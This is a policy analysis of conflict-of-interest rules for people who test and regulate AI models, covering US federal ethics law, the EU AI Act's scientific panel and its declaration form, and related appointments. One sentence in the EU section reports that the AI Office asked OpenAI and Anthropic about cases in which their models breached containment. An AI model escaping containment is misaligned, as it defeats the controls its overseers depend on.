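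The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000. No later change appears in the agency's rulemaking record (*Public Participation Opportunities*) or its list of advisories up to 30 November 2026.

Shares in a private company get no exemption, whatever they are worth. This rule covered all Anthropic shares until November 2026, when the company went public at $83 a share, according to the Associated Press. At that price, an institute employee could own up to 180 shares, worth $14,940, and still test Anthropic's models, because the exemption for publicly traded shares covers holdings of up to $15,000.

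The table shows what an employee with 180 Anthropic shares could work on before the listing and after it, with the shares valued at the offer price. It assumes that the family owns no other AI shares and that the employee has not worked for Anthropic in the past year.

| Task | Before the listing | After the listing, at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an Anthropic model | Barred without a waiver | Allowed (limit: 180 shares) |
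| Testing a rival's model, if the result would affect Anthropic | Barred without a waiver | Allowed (limit: 301 shares) |
| Writing guidelines for the few companies that build the most advanced models, if they would affect Anthropic | Barred without a waiver | Allowed (limit: 301 shares) |
| Improving statistical methods for AI tests of every kind | Allowed | Allowed |

The employee could go over the limit within hours, because it applies to the holding's current market value. Anthropic's shares closed their first day up 17%, which made 180 of them worth about $17,500. An employee who knows that a holding has passed $15,000 must stop working on the matter, sell the excess or seek a waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations suggests giving a broker a standing order to sell if the value goes over the limit.

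The exemption does not cover stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs), because neither counts as a security under it. RSUs are a company's promise to give an employee shares later if the employee stays. The exemption can therefore cover $14,000 of ordinary shares in a listed developer but not $1,000 of its unvested RSUs. According to the Office of Government Ethics, the potential for a conflict begins when the employee receives the RSUs, even though they may not vest for years. It ends if the employee forfeits them on leaving the company.

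Treating private and listed shares differently makes administrative sense, since listed shares have a known price and are easy to sell, but the distinction has less to do with motive. An employee with a single private share is subject to the ban, while one with 180 listed shares is not, despite having more to gain. The exemption mostly helps people who bought a few shares as an investment. A researcher who spent several years at a successful developer would probably own far too many to qualify.

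The rules are looser for investment funds. Employees can hold any amount in a diversified mutual fund, even one that owns shares in a developer they test. An employee's funds concentrated in any one sector are exempt if together they are worth no more than $50,000. AI-themed funds are not always easy to classify, and the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance on classifying "thematic" funds in September 2024.

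### Waivers and forced sales

An employee with too many shares for the exemption can ask for a waiver. They must first disclose the interest in full to the official responsible for their appointment, who must decide in writing that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect their work. Such a decision would be difficult to justify for someone with most of their wealth in the company whose model they would test. Outside members of official advisory committees can get a waiver on the ground that they are needed, as the FDA's advisers do.

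In July 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced that its public database would list people who receive the first kind of waiver. Agencies can still withhold details that are exempt under freedom of information law. The list also doesn't cover employees who keep their shares and rely on recusal, which requires no permission. Most of them don't have to put a recusal in writing unless an ethics official or manager asks.

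The agency can order an employee to sell shares that create a substantial conflict with the employee's duties or the agency's mission. An employee who has to sell can apply to the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which defers the capital gains tax. For example, a researcher who bought 10,000 shares at $5 each and has to sell them at $83 would have a taxable gain of $780,000. With a certificate, the researcher can put the proceeds into government bonds or a diversified fund and pay the tax only when they sell that investment.

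An employee who sells before the certificate of divestiture arrives loses the tax deferral. Private shares can be harder to sell, since the owner may need to find a buyer or accept payment in instalments. In August 2025 the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance for agencies on certificates for both kinds of sale. Part-time advisers who are special government employees can't get a certificate.

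### The years after leaving a developer

Even after selling every share in a former employer, a researcher may have to wait before testing its model, because a separate impartiality rule generally applies for a year after they leave the company. During that year, they should stay out of any particular matter in which the company is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. A breach can lead to discipline but isn't a crime.

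The agency's ethics official can let the employee take part anyway. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the employee's reputation for integrity is not a relevant consideration in that decision. The same provision covers a spouse's employer, and employees can use its procedure for any other circumstance that might cast doubt on their impartiality.

The one-year rule is narrow. A researcher who left Anthropic last month can't test its next model without permission, but could test OpenAI's if they no longer had a financial interest in Anthropic. They could also help write guidelines for the whole industry. Someone who had spent years competing with OpenAI might not judge its model neutrally, and the main text of the rule doesn't cover that.

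A longer bar of two years applies after what the rules now call a covered payment, a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer. The older version, shown in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (2021), covered only payments the employee received before entering government, and the two years started on the day the payment arrived. The current version applies whether the employee received the payment before or after entering government.

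This rule matters for AI because a developer might let a departing researcher keep RSUs that would normally lapse. The two-year bar should not apply if the developer speeds up vesting under an existing policy that treats all departing employees alike. If it makes a special arrangement for someone going into government, the researcher may have to stay off the company's matters for two years. Paying someone early for shares that have already vested is less of a problem, because they were already entitled to the money.

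### Company pay during government service

Section 209 of the same title makes it a crime for a developer to top up a federal researcher's pay for government work, and both the researcher and whoever makes the payment can go to prison. British secondees, by contrast, often stay on their home employer's payroll.

In March 2026 the Justice Department issued a clarification about Tech Force, a programme to bring technologists into government for one or two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, was setting up the programme, and more than twenty companies had joined, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Their employees would take unpaid leave, but their restricted stock units would continue to vest. OPM argued that nearly everyone it wanted to recruit had deferred pay of this kind and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable.

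*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a formal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, found that this arrangement does not in itself break the law. A payment violates Section 209 only if it is intentionally and directly linked to the government work. The department uses six factors to look for that link, including the company's dealings with the agency, the employee's power to influence the government on the company's behalf, and whether people outside government would get the same payment. In the case it considered, the company had awarded the RSUs before anyone discussed a government job, and they would have vested during any other kind of leave.

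The opinion depends on several assumptions that fit an AI testing centre poorly. OPM told the Office of Legal Counsel to assume that participants would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company, and that they would work on technology projects rather than make policy. The example was a large listed company with varied customers, and the Office did not consider start-ups, whose policies are less settled. However, it said that its conclusions could apply to people in a similar position outside Tech Force, so the US centre could in principle recruit researchers this way.

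Researchers on leave from an AI company would be of limited use as testers. They are still the company's employees, so section 208 treats the company's financial interests as their own, and their restricted stock units are not exempt. They could not test their employer's models, and they might have to avoid competitors' models too if the results affected their employer. That could leave them with little to do, because there are only a handful of developers to test.

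Critics of Tech Force made a similar point about government AI work in general. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that he would have refused to let people with AI stock advise on AI: "I am not going to have an ethics lawyer have to babysit you." Cynthia Brown of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why people who wanted to serve could not simply leave their companies. An OPM spokesperson said the opinion gave "much-needed clarity" and would help the government recruit.

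### What researchers disclose

Federal staff report their finances on one of two forms, under rules in the eCFR's *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture*. Senior officials file a public report, which anyone can request and which gives each asset's value as a range. Less senior employees file a confidential report if their duties could affect outside companies, for example through contracts or grants. This report lists assets without their values, and only the government sees it.

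Most of the US centre's researchers probably file the confidential form or no form at all. The confidential form shows whether a researcher owns Anthropic shares but not how many, so an ethics official would have to ask. This matters more now that Anthropic has listed, because whether the researcher can test the company's models depends on the size of the holding.

Political changes to the civil service have not changed these duties so far. In July 2026 the Office of Government Ethics' *Exempting Certain Career Federal Employees From Ethics Reporting Requirements* (2026) preserved the filing status of jobs that the government moves into Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career staff who influence policy. Staff who filed confidential reports before the move will continue to do so.

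### Guests, assignees and part-time advisers

People can work at the US centre without an ordinary federal job. In December 2025 CAISI, as the centre was then called, advertised guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits alongside federal posts. The advertisement contained nothing about conflicts of interest.

Guest researchers have the weakest coverage. Section 208 applies to federal officers and employees, including special government employees, so it does not normally bind a guest who works under an agreement with NIST and has no federal appointment. The agreement can impose similar duties, but NIST does not appear to have published the terms for guests who help test AI models. It should publish them, because a guest may see the same results as an employee.

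Academics and nonprofit staff can also come on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Their home institution usually keeps paying their salary, and the government may reimburse it. Congress authorised these loans, so the salary is not an illegal top-up. Section 208 applies to people on loan as it does to employees, and it treats a university's financial interests as those of a professor on leave from it.

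The Code of Federal Regulations relaxes this rule for people on leave from universities, who may work on a general policy that affects their university only as one of many. For instance, a professor could help write standards for all research grants, but could not design a programme that only two or three universities, including their own, were equipped to join.

Section 208 can allow researchers to test a developer's model even if the developer funds their research. In another official example, a university researcher sits on a committee assessing a company's heart device while the company pays the university to help develop a kidney device. The researcher may take part because the committee's decision will not affect the kidney contract. If the committee were assessing the kidney device, section 208 would apply. By the same reasoning, a professor whose laboratory receives Google money for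 interpretability research could test a Google model for dangerous biological knowledge, as long as the result did not affect the grant. The criminal law would allow it, but an ethics official might still doubt the professor's impartiality.

If they sit on an official advisory committee, special government employees such as the FDA's part-time advisers may work on general matters that affect their main employer as one of a class. For example, a drug company's chemist can help write standards for vaccine trials even if the company is developing a vaccine. This exemption covers their job but not their shares in the employer. Since AI developers often pay in shares and RSUs, few of their employees could rely on it without a waiver.

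### Paul Christiano and RAND

The first public disputes over the US centre were mainly about donors and beliefs. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. According to its unnamed sources, they feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and they objected to what they saw as a rushed hiring process. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much AI safety research. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety in April.

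Section 208 did not apply to the staff's main complaint, because belonging to a movement is not a financial interest. The IPCC's policy would also have classed the complaint as a question of bias, not conflict. Christiano's professional ties were more relevant. He had led a research team at OpenAI, which he left in 2021, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Until April 2024 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down to take the government job.

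The centre signed its testing agreement with Anthropic four months later. The one-year rule covers organisations for which an employee recently served as a trustee, but the trust is legally separate from the company, so the rule may not have covered Anthropic automatically. An ethics official could still have required a recusal or authorised Christiano to take part. Publishing the official's decision would have addressed a more specific concern than the one his colleagues raised.

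In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new institute. They complained that NIST had not announced a competition for the money and questioned the quality of research in the AI safety field. Politico reported that NIST was planning a partnership with RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds effective altruist groups. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

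RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was another of Anthropic's trustees until that month. Anthropic said he left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Section 208 had little bearing on the proposed partnership because Matheny was not a NIST employee. As the committee argued, an open competition would have been the better safeguard.

### Advisers with a donor in common

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) raised the donor question again, this time about the White House, where Matheny worked from March 2021 to June 2022. He had earlier founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and he brought in one of its senior staff, Ben Buchanan, to help with AI policy. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown paid his salary, and the government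 reimbursed Georgetown every month.

The Georgetown centre got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the government. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has since urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

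Buchanan told the newspaper that he had carefully followed the law and the ethics rules, and had taken direction only from the president and senior White House officials. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper sought comment from Matheny through RAND, but its report includes no response from him. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

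The reported facts do not show that anyone broke section 208. Georgetown's interests counted as Buchanan's, but those of a donor to Georgetown did not, let alone those of a company the donor had invested in. The facts also do not show that Moskovitz influenced the chip policy. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and many people with no connection to Anthropic favoured the restrictions on national security grounds.

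Senator Ted Cruz had made a broader accusation in letters to federal agencies in 2024, that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". The accusation is difficult to test, partly because neither financial disclosure form requires employees to name the funders of their previous or home institution. Requiring this of people on loan would take little effort. Ethics officials would then at least know when an assignee's salary depended on an investor in a company whose model the assignee was about to test.

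## The European Union: the AI Office and its scientific panel, 2024–2026

The 60 outside experts who advise the European Commission's AI Office must publish their interests, while most researchers at the US centre report theirs privately or not at all. The experts must also declare support given to their research institution, which the US forms omit. The European rules are weaker on shares and past employment. A candidate could leave a developer the day before applying to the panel and keep all their shares in it, unless officials judged this created a conflict.

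Conflicts of interest on the panel could have legal consequences, because the AI Office enforces the AI Act against the companies that the panel discusses. The experts first met in person on 23 November 2026. By then they had contributed questions to the office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which the companies' models had breached containment. Someone who had worked for either company, or still owned shares in it, might have had a reason to make those questions easier or harder.

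### What the law requires

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the experts to be independent of any "provider", the Act's term for an organisation that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the market, or into service, under its own name. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must draw up a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest" (text from ai-act-law.eu).

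The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported that the final version differed significantly from an earlier draft on conflicts of interest. Four of its articles contain most of the relevant rules:

- Article 6 gives the panel a secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat must identify and manage potential conflicts.
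- Article 7 lets the Commission choose members for each task after consulting the panel's chair. It must consider possible conflicts along with expertise and availability. It can appoint one rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors.
- Article 10 bars experts from working for a provider during their two-year term. They must declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or that people could reasonably think does so, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.
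- Article 12 requires the secretariat to publish the experts' names, CVs and declarations.

Article 7 also requires officials to check, before the Commission hires a panel expert to evaluate a model, whether the evaluation would affect the expert's impartiality in a current panel task. If it would, the expert gives up the panel task and can still do the evaluation. This prevents an expert from testing a model for the Commission and then advising it on the results as an independent panel member.

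The conflict-of-interest checks on individual tasks work best when the Commission assigns the work. Panel members can also decide on their own initiative to prepare a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission does not have to choose who drafts an alert, so the panel's own rules of procedure have to keep people with conflicts out of the drafting.

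Recusals can also make it harder to issue these alerts. An alert needs the support of at least 31 of the panel's 60 members, a simple majority. If five experts with ties to a developer stay out of the vote, 31 of the other 55 must still support the alert, so the recusals help the developer as much as five votes against it would. Counting only the members who are free to vote would fix this, though it might require a change to the regulation.

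A rapporteur with the support of a third of the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Before seeing it, the rapporteur and contributors must promise in writing to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it confidential. They don't have to declare their interests again at that point, although a tie that seemed harmless on appointment could matter a lot once an expert is reading one company's internal documents.

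### Contracts with developers

The regulation and the Commission's call for applications describe the independence requirement differently. Under Article 10 of the regulation, an expert may not be an employee of a provider or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". This allows trivial contracts, such as a paid chatbot subscription, but leaves unclear whether an expert may have more serious ones, such as an agreement to test a model for a small fee.

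The European Commission invited applications to the panel on 16 June 2025 in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) barred candidates from being employed by an AI provider, or having any contractual relationship with one, from the day they applied until the end of their term.

Read literally, the call excludes anyone who has accepted a chatbot's terms of service. It could also exclude employees of many universities, because a university that builds a tutoring system and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider under the Act. The European Commission says most of the experts work in academia, so it presumably did not apply the wording this strictly.

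The regulation is the binding text and would probably prevail in a dispute. But the difference could have affected who applied. A careful researcher with a small testing contract might have read the call and decided not to apply, while another with a similar contract applied and explained why the contract did not matter. The Commission could prevent this in the next round by listing the contracts it considers harmless and barring applicants who hold any others.

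Both versions also miss most research grants, because a developer that funds a university laboratory normally signs the contract with the university rather than the professor. They don't cover former employees either. The EU's medicines and food agencies restrict experts for several years after most industry work, but a developer's former employee can join the AI panel immediately if officials see no conflict.

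### The declaration form

Every candidate had to complete the same declaration form, which covers eight subjects. The Commission rejected incomplete forms under the terms of the call.

| Subject | What experts must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation | Past five years |
| Decisions and advice | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on a scientific advisory body | Past five years |
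| Research support | Grants, sponsorship, fellowships, rents and non-monetary support, for the expert or their research institution | Past five years |
| Investments | More than €10,000 in one organisation, or at least 5% of its votes | Current |
| Intellectual property | Patents, trademarks, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
| Public positions | Testimony or expert opinions for an organisation, and posts in which they represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years for testimony and opinions |
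| Family | Relevant interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents | Not specified |
| Anything else | Other facts that could seem to undermine their independence | Not specified |

The investment threshold applies separately to each organisation, so an expert could own €9,000 of shares in each of ten AI companies, €90,000 in total, and truthfully answer "no" to the investment question. The last question and the regulation's general duty might still require a declaration, but the expert would have to decide that the combined holding mattered. The American exemption for listed shares is better in this respect because its limit applies to the total held in all the affected companies.

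Experts also don't have to state how much a declared investment is worth. The form has columns for the investment, the organisation's name and a description, but not for a value, so a stake of €11,000 could look the same as one of €11 million. The guidance does not explain how to value shares in a private company or whether to include unvested options, and a former employee of a developer is likely to hold both. Asking for a range of values, as the American public report does, would show officials and readers roughly how large a stake is without revealing the exact figure.

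The question about research support is much better because it covers money and non-monetary help from both companies and nonprofits with an interest in the panel's field. A grant from a foundation that funds AI safety research should therefore appear, even if the foundation makes no AI products. Free access to a model or donated computing time could also count.

Experts on the AI panel must declare support for the research institution they belong to, which could be a team of five or a university with thousands of employees. They don't have to give the amount or its share of the institution's budget. On the form, one company-funded studentship in another department could therefore look the same as funding for an expert's whole laboratory. The food agency's 25% limit on private research funding, by contrast, requires officials to work out how much an expert depends on it.

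A drafting error may allow paid staff at nonprofits to leave their jobs off the form. The form defines a "legal entity" as a business or another organisation that gets a significant part of its funding from commercial sources, and calls nonprofits "bodies". The question about work covers paid jobs at legal entities but only unpaid posts at bodies. Read literally, it requires a volunteer at an AI safety charity to declare the post but doesn't require a paid researcher there to do so. The researcher's CV would normally show the job, though, and sensible applicants would declare it anyway.

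The family question covers parents and adult children, which the American criminal law does not, but it leaves out siblings, close friends and partners who have not married or registered their relationship. The question about public positions covers non-financial interests, so a researcher who has campaigned for a pause in AI development may have to declare it. The climate panel would not count such opinions as a conflict of interest. Collecting this information is reasonable, since readers may want to know it, but officials should not use it to exclude everyone who has taken a public position on AI.

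### Who assesses the declarations

The AI Office assesses the declarations. According to the privacy statement attached to the call, its staff also check public information, such as an applicant's publications, for possible conflicts. The British auditors found no evidence of routine checks in the public bodies they spoke to.

A candidate who declares an interest can still be appointed. If officials decide that the interest creates no conflict, the candidate can join the panel without restrictions. If they find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the candidate or appoint them with restrictions. These can exclude the expert from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion, or from particular discussions and votes.

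The medicines agency's rules specify which restrictions apply to each kind of interest, but the guidance leaves officials to decide according to the "specific circumstances" of each case. Two people who left the same developer in the same month could therefore be treated differently. American auditors found this kind of inconsistency among the FDA's advisers in the 1970s. The guidance also doesn't mention selling shares. Officials could presumably suggest a sale to someone they would otherwise reject, but candidates cannot know in advance whether that would be enough.

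The AI Office also has an incentive to be lenient, because it needs the experts. It had to fill 60 places with specialists in subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The regulation calls for at least one expert from each EU country, and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if a suitable candidate applies. Malta, Cyprus and Luxembourg each have one. If a small country had only one strong candidate, rejecting that person over a conflict could leave the country without a member. A separate ethics team within the Commission would be better placed to decide, because it would not have to find a replacement.

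The chair also needs a separate rule, because officials consult the chair before they assign a task, which lets the chair influence who reviews which company. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Neither the regulation nor the call specifies who advises on an assignment if the chair has a conflict. The vice-chair is the obvious choice, and the rules of procedure would be a good place to require this.

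### What the public can see

The European Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its web page on the panel lists the members' names and nationalities but not their employers. A separate file contains their biographies and declarations. The page gives no total for how many members have worked for, owned shares in or received money from a developer, so readers have to count them from the individual entries.

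According to the form, the Commission will take technical steps to keep declarations out of search results. This partly protects experts' relatives, whose interests may appear on a public website because of someone else's appointment. But a journalist who searches for an expert's name may not find the declaration without already knowing about the panel. The Commission could remove relatives' names and let search engines index the rest.

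Declarations stay online only while the expert serves on the panel, and the AI Office keeps the personal data only for the panel's term. If each group's declarations disappear when its members leave, researchers could not use the Commission's website for a long-run study of the AI panel like Pham-Kanter's study of FDA committees.

The regulation also does not require the Commission to publish its decisions about conflicts. A reader can find out that an expert has an interest in a developer but may not learn whether officials excluded that expert from work concerning the developer. Opinions are normally public, but Article 12 does not require the Commission to name their rapporteurs and contributors. The AI Office could follow the example of the British medicines regulator's board minutes and list in each opinion its authors and anyone who did not take part because of a conflict.

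### Ties among the 60 experts

The Commission says the experts who are not academics work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. This is consistent with the ban on current employees of developers, though the panel includes people who used to work for them.

At least three members worked for a developer within the five years before the application deadline of 14 September 2025. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, Jacob Hilton was a researcher there until 2023, and Karl Tuyls was a researcher at Google DeepMind. All three jobs fall within the period the form covers. The members would also have to declare any shares worth more than €10,000 that they still own in a former employer. Their past jobs alone do not show that any of them has a conflict, and a former employee may be more critical of a company than an outsider.

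Other members come from organisations that work with developers. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, a nonprofit that also tests developers' models. METR has said it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but that they have given it free model access and computing credits.

The rules are unclear about these arrangements. A testing agreement is usually between the developer and the organisation, so an employee has no personal contract with the developer. That distinction matters less for a founder or chief executive, who may have negotiated the agreement and whose organisation may depend on it continuing. Free model access could count as non-monetary research support. A paid testing contract is a sale of services, so it doesn't fit well under the question about research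 and might be declared only under "anything else".

A testing organisation can also depend on a developer for model access, as the UK institute does. An expert from such an organisation might hesitate to support an alert about that developer's model. The Commission should ask directly whether an expert's employer has a testing or access agreement with any developer, what the employer receives in return, and who can end the agreement.

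Some members work for campaigning or research nonprofits for which the panel's public record shows no such role. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, announced that its research scientist Mantas Mazeika had joined the panel (CAIS (2026)). If a colleague or director at an expert's nonprofit advises a developer, the expert does not have to answer a specific question about it. The regulation's general duty would apply only if the expert thought the role could affect how people saw the expert's independence.

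### Whether these conflicts can be managed

Before the panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued that the Commission should appoint nobody with a conflict of interest to it. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan told the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

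They also warned in the letter that developers would successfully challenge the Commission's decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 14 March 2024 in *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. D&A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the Commission had refused on the medicines agency's advice. One of the outside experts the agency consulted had a role in developing a rival product, and the court annulled the refusal.

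EU institutions must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, so a company that challenges a decision doesn't have to prove that an expert treated it unfairly. In the Hopveus case, the court did not uphold the decision even though the expert was one of several people giving advice, because a conflict affecting a single member could compromise the impartiality of the assessment.

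For the AI Office, the ruling makes ties to a developer's competitors as important as ties to the developer itself. If the office acted against OpenAI on the advice of an expert who owned shares in Anthropic, OpenAI would have good reason to complain, and officials who had looked only for links to OpenAI would have missed the problem. The declaration form covers interests across the whole field, so the office can check for ties to rivals if it chooses to.

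The comparison with medicines is limited because the medicines agency gives the Commission a formal scientific opinion on whether to authorise a drug, while the AI Office can gather its own evidence and may use the panel for only part of a case. A court might give less weight to one expert's conflict if the office could show that it had reached its conclusion independently. But using a conflicted expert would still be an avoidable risk, since the office has plenty of others to choose from.

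ICCL's practical argument is weaker. In its letter, ICCL approvingly quotes an American official who said it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", then assures the Commission that it will not be difficult to set up an excellent and impartial panel. These claims are hard to reconcile. If company money is as common in universities as ICCL suggests, a strict ban would exclude many of the best candidates, especially in a small field with national quotas. ICCL's fallback suggestion is more sensible. Experts with conflicts could join the advisory forum, a separate body in which companies and campaign groups openly take part.

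*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, published in Tech Policy Press while the Commission was choosing members, argued instead that experts' contacts with industry need not be a problem as long as the panel also has a decent number of experts without them. It argued that Europe had set up countless expert groups made up only of generalists, with mixed results, and that the new panel needed people who knew the most advanced systems. Such people often have contacts with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses.

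A balanced membership helps when all 60 people discuss a general question, such as how to measure the computing power used to train a model. It helps much less with individual tasks, which the Commission can give to one rapporteur and two contributors. If two of those three people have ties to the company concerned, the independence of the other 57 may have little effect on the draft. The Hopveus ruling also suggests that having colleagues without conflicts doesn't necessarily make up for one expert's conflict.

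The panel is large enough to allow a compromise. The Commission could let experts with past industry ties work on general methods, but choose only experts without ties to any of the affected developers for work on a particular model. With 60 members, it should usually be able to find three experts without such ties. A national testing institute has less freedom because it has fewer specialists in each subject. The FDA's committees lost expertise after Congress tightened the rules, which is a good reason not to exclude people with industry experience from the whole panel.

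### Employees of the AI Office

The AI Office is part of a Commission department, so its permanent officials come under the EU Staff Regulations, which bind officials across the EU institutions. Most of the same duties apply to its temporary and contract staff. The scientific panel's rules do not apply to the office's employees.

Article 11 of the Staff Regulations requires the Commission to check candidates for personal interests that could impair their independence before hiring them. Candidates report any actual or potential conflict on a special form. Employees may not accept outside payments or favours without permission. Under Article 11a, they must not deal with a matter in which they have a family, financial or other personal interest that could impair their independence. They must report such a matter immediately, and the Commission can then reassign it.

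Article 11a also restricts shareholdings. Employees may not keep or acquire an interest in a business that is subject to their institution's authority, or has dealings with it, if the size or nature of the interest could impair their independence. This matters for the AI Office because the AI Act brought developers of general-purpose models under the Commission's authority. The article sets no fixed threshold, unlike the American exemption of $15,000. A small holding that is acceptable for someone who organises meetings may be unacceptable for someone who evaluates the company's model.

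This is somewhat stricter than the British guidance but less predictable than a flat ban. A recruit from a developer can't tell from the Staff Regulations whether they will have to sell their holdings, and may have to resign from a well-paid job before finding out. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how it usually treats vested shares, options and investment funds.

Article 13, an unusual EU rule, requires officials to tell the Commission if their spouse has a paid job. If the job is incompatible with the official's duties, and the official can't promise that the spouse will give it up within a set time, the Commission decides whether to move the official to another post. If an official tests models made by their spouse's employer, a transfer within the AI Office would normally be enough to resolve the conflict.

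Employees also need permission for outside work, paid or unpaid, and the Staff Regulations restrict some jobs after they leave the EU institutions. The articles on interests during employment do not require the AI Office to publish its employees' declarations, so the public knows more about the interests of an outside expert who may advise on two or three tasks than about those of the official who writes the final assessment.

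### Consultants and the code of practice

Rules for individuals cannot fully deal with conflicts of interest at companies that the Commission hires. In 2025 campaigners complained about consultants working on the general-purpose AI code of practice to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, so changes to the code's wording can affect what they have to do and spend.

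A consultancy may sell services to an AI developer while helping the Commission with rules for that developer. Each consultant on the project could have no personal interest to declare, because the interest belongs to the firm. Consultants can influence the code even if independent experts write it, for example by summarising thousands of comments or deciding which ones to point out to the drafters.

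EU financial rules let the Commission reject a bidder with conflicting professional interests that could harm its performance of the contract. To apply this properly, officials need to know the firm's major clients, parent company and commercial partnerships with developers. They also need to ask again if the firm's ownership changes during the project. Publishing a short account of this assessment with the contract notice would let outsiders see which relationships officials had considered.

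### The special envoy for industrial AI

In June 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. This was its most disputed AI appointment of the year, though the post was outside both the panel and the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* said that he would be an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027, that his expertise was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission", and that officials had assessed the appointment thoroughly beforehand.

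Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reported on 4 June that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards during his appointment, including those of Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses. The Commission also mentioned safeguards for after he leaves, when he could return to industry, but a spokesperson gave no details when journalists asked about conflicts of interest.

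Suspending his board role stops Snabe from taking part in the company's decisions while he advises the Commission. It does not in itself affect any shares or options he may have received. Because he can expect to return in less than a year, he resembles a secondee more than someone who has left industry. No one can judge whether suspension is enough until the Commission discloses his financial interests and the subjects he must avoid.

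His role at Siemens looks like the more serious conflict. The envoy's job is to help European industry use more AI and to give the Commission a report with practical recommendations. Siemens sells industrial software and equipment, so it could benefit from almost any policy that encouraged factories to adopt AI. Agence Europe did not name Siemens among the suspended roles, and MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) still described Snabe as Siemens's chairman in September. If he is still chairman, recusing himself from decisions about Siemens would leave him very little to advise on.

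The appointment quickly drew criticism, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported on 9 June. The next day, campaign groups asked the Commission to cancel the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), cited the Commission's rules on special advisers, which require the commissioner who appoints an adviser to ensure that the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with their future duties. It also cited Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, which applies to special advisers as well as officials.

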